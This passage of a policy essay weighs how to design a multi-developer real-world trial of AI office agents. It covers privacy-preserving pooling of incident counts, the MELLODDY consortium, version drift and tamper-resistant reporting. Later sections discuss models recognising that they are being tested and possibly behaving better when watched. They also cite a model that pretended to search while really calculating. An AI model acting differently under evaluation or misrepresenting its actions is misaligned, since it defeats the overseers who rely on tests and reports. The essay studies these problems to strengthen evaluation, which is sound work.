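Frontier developers already have far more records than the office trial would produce. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. If none had contained a particular failure, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 430,000. OpenAI therefore does not need 3,000 more tasks to measure how often its models fail in ordinary chats.

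OpenAI could still learn something new from the office trial, because the analysis left out business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. It also assessed only the model's last reply in each conversation. Office staff know whether the agent paid the right invoice, but the developer may see only a message that the payment went through. Since all three agents get the same mix of work, a difference between them is harder to attribute to differences in their customers.

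An easier way to compare developers would be to give all their models the same public conversations. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, removed the last reply from each and had OpenAI's newer models write a replacement. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons, the results correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in real use, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The estimated rates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used OpenAI's own recent conversations.

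That is useful for a method that needs so few resources, and outsiders could apply it to any developer's models. But the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and none involves an agent working in an office's accounts. The researchers say someone would have to validate the method separately for agents.

### Adding up figures that nobody may see

After the trial, the developers might want to apply its incident definitions to their own customer logs and pool the counts. If only two contribute, each can subtract its own count from the total to find the other's. With three, each learns only the sum of the other two counts, but any two could share their counts to work out the third's. A total of zero would also reveal that every developer's count was zero, however many contributed.

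Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of several parties' figures but not the figures themselves. Suppose companies A, B and C have 4, 7 and 2 incidents. Each pair of companies secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99: 31 for A and B, 58 for A and C, and 12 for B and C. In each pair, one company adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it. If a company's result is below 0 or above 99, it adds or subtracts 100 until the result is back in range.

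- A sends 4 + 31 + 58 = 93.
- B sends 7 − 31 + 12 = −12, which becomes 88.
- C sends 2 − 58 − 12 = −68, which becomes 32.

The intermediary adds 93, 88 and 32 to get 213, then subtracts 200, which leaves 13. This is the correct total because every random number has been added once and subtracted once. The intermediary can't learn anything about A's count from the 93 alone, since A could have sent 93 with any count from 0 to 99.

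The method hides each count from the intermediary but does not prevent subtraction or collusion. The intermediary also cannot tell whether C had only two incidents or left out ten others. Changes in membership can also reveal a company's count. If C drops out next month and the total falls from 13 to 11, the others can guess that C had about two.

Differential privacy limits what can be learned by subtraction by adding random noise to the published total. The noise must be large enough that adding or removing one contribution would barely change what outsiders see. At a common setting (a privacy parameter of 1), hiding a single incident requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is tolerable in a total of 13. Hiding a company's entire count, which could be as high as 20, requires a standard deviation of about 28, which makes the total useless. Differential privacy works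 much better for protecting one customer among thousands than one developer among three.

Secure hardware could let developers check how incidents are counted. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's operator cannot read, and can sign a statement of what they are running. Each developer could then confirm that the machine will only count incidents before sending it any logs. However, *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) explains that trust in these statements depends on keys that the chip maker controls. The protection can also fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one line of AMD processors. Secure hardware also would not reduce what the published total reveals.

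An ordinary intermediary with a strict contract is probably enough for the office trial, because it runs the tasks and needs the logs anyway. The cryptography is more useful for pooling counts from customer logs, which developers have stronger reasons to keep private.

### MELLODDY's ten drug companies

Drug companies have used secure aggregation on data they regarded as trade secrets. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes MELLODDY, a three-year European project in which ten drug companies jointly trained models to predict how chemical compounds behave. The data covered more than 2.6 billion measurements, according to the project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022).

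Each company trained on its own data, kept one part of its model private, and sent only masked updates for the part they all shared. An attacker who got hold of one company's unmasked update could tell with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether that company had used a particular compound. As long as all ten companies stayed in every round, masking hid which company had used the compound, though an attacker could still discover that one of them had. A company that joined or left alone could be identified, so the team suggested that companies join or leave only in groups. It rejected differential privacy because the noise made the models too inaccurate.

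The companies relied on cryptography, an outside firm's audit of the platform, and a requirement that at least three drug companies review every later change to the code.

All ten companies benefited. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the shared models were typically 4 per cent better at classifying compounds as active or inactive and 2 per cent better at estimating the strength of an effect. The 4 per cent is a share of the distance to a perfect score, so if a company's own model scored 0.70, the shared model would score about 0.71. The range of compounds for which the models could make confident predictions grew by 10 per cent. A later review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, puts that growth at 12 per cent and calls the improvements modest.

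MELLODDY is good evidence that rivals can compute something together without showing one another their data. It is weaker evidence that they would report their own failures, because the project could not make any company's product look bad. The security analysis also assumed that companies had no incentive to submit false data, since doing so would probably damage their own models most. A developer that left out half its incidents would not damage its own model. Someone would have to audit the counts, and that person would need to see the logs that the cryptography was meant to protect.

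### Models that change, and models that recognise a test

Developers update their products often, so the agent in week 12 of a trial may differ from the one that started it. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and its successor. Changes to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this.

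The best solution is to freeze the instructions, tools and filters for the trial as well as the model. If a developer has to fix a security flaw, the new version can enter as a separate product, as new drugs did in I-SPY 2. An older agent could also do some of the tasks throughout the trial. If its results get worse too, the work has probably become harder. Customers may have moved on from the frozen version by the time the results come out, so a short trial repeated every few months would be more useful than a long one.

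A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Exam-style questions often made the tests recognisable.

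One of the best arguments for testing in real offices is that the work is real, so the agent sees far fewer signs that it is being tested. The intermediary could still reveal the test by naming an account "trial 3" or adding odd instructions about logging. Using ordinary business accounts would avoid both problems and make it harder for a developer to recognise the trial and give it special treatment.

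The organisers can check whether agents recognise the office trial as a test by comparing how often they say they are being tested in the trial and in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) made this comparison for a model's safety tests and found similar rates outside the jailbreak tests. The trial should compare each agent only with the same developer's ordinary traffic, because differences between developers' agents could reflect style rather than test detection. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked rated records produced by one of Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use than other models' records.

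A model can also recognise a test without saying so. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings, but rivals would be reluctant to allow that in a joint trial. Developers could run the internal checks themselves and report only how often their models seemed to recognise a test. For very dangerous situations, the problem may have no full solution, and an office trial can't show how an agent would behave with control of a power station. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) built tests from the institute's own coding sessions but concluded that models may reasonably suspect a test when the stakes are higher than in any job they currently do.

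### Harm to outsiders, and results that developers would rather hide

Williams and colleagues object to letting an unreleased model act on live systems, because the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict. The office trial avoids the worst of this risk by using only agents already on sale, which the offices could have bought anyway. The developers can first test a new version with simulated tools. When OpenAI's researchers gave their simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code and other background, another model could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones. It picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5 per cent of the time.

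The simulation still can't show every effect on the outside world, so the live agents need limits on what they can spend, delete and contact. The intermediary should test that those limits work before the first task. But tight limits make the trial less realistic, and an agent that behaves well with a £200 spending limit may not do so with a £20,000 limit. The organisers could raise the limits in stages, provided they report the results for each stage separately.

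Developers also have an interest in hiding bad results. Kaur found that only one result in nine public documents from frontier developers gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. A developer can mislead people by omitting these numbers, without saying anything false.

The remedy is to take the decision away from the developer before the trial starts. The organisers can publish the incident definitions, number of tasks and method of analysis in advance, and the contracts can forbid anyone to withdraw results afterwards. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before checking them against real use. They then reported that they had underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model misbehaved by using its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers chose to publish this, whereas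 in the office trial the intermediary would hold the logs and publish the incident count even if the developer objected.

The contract should also specify how much access and time the intermediary gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little of either.

The developer with the most to hide may refuse to join. Because the trial uses products already on sale, the intermediary could buy that developer's agent like any other customer and test it, if the terms of service allow it to publish the results. The intermediary could count the agent's failures, but without the developer's help it could not keep the version from changing during the trial or find out why the agent failed.
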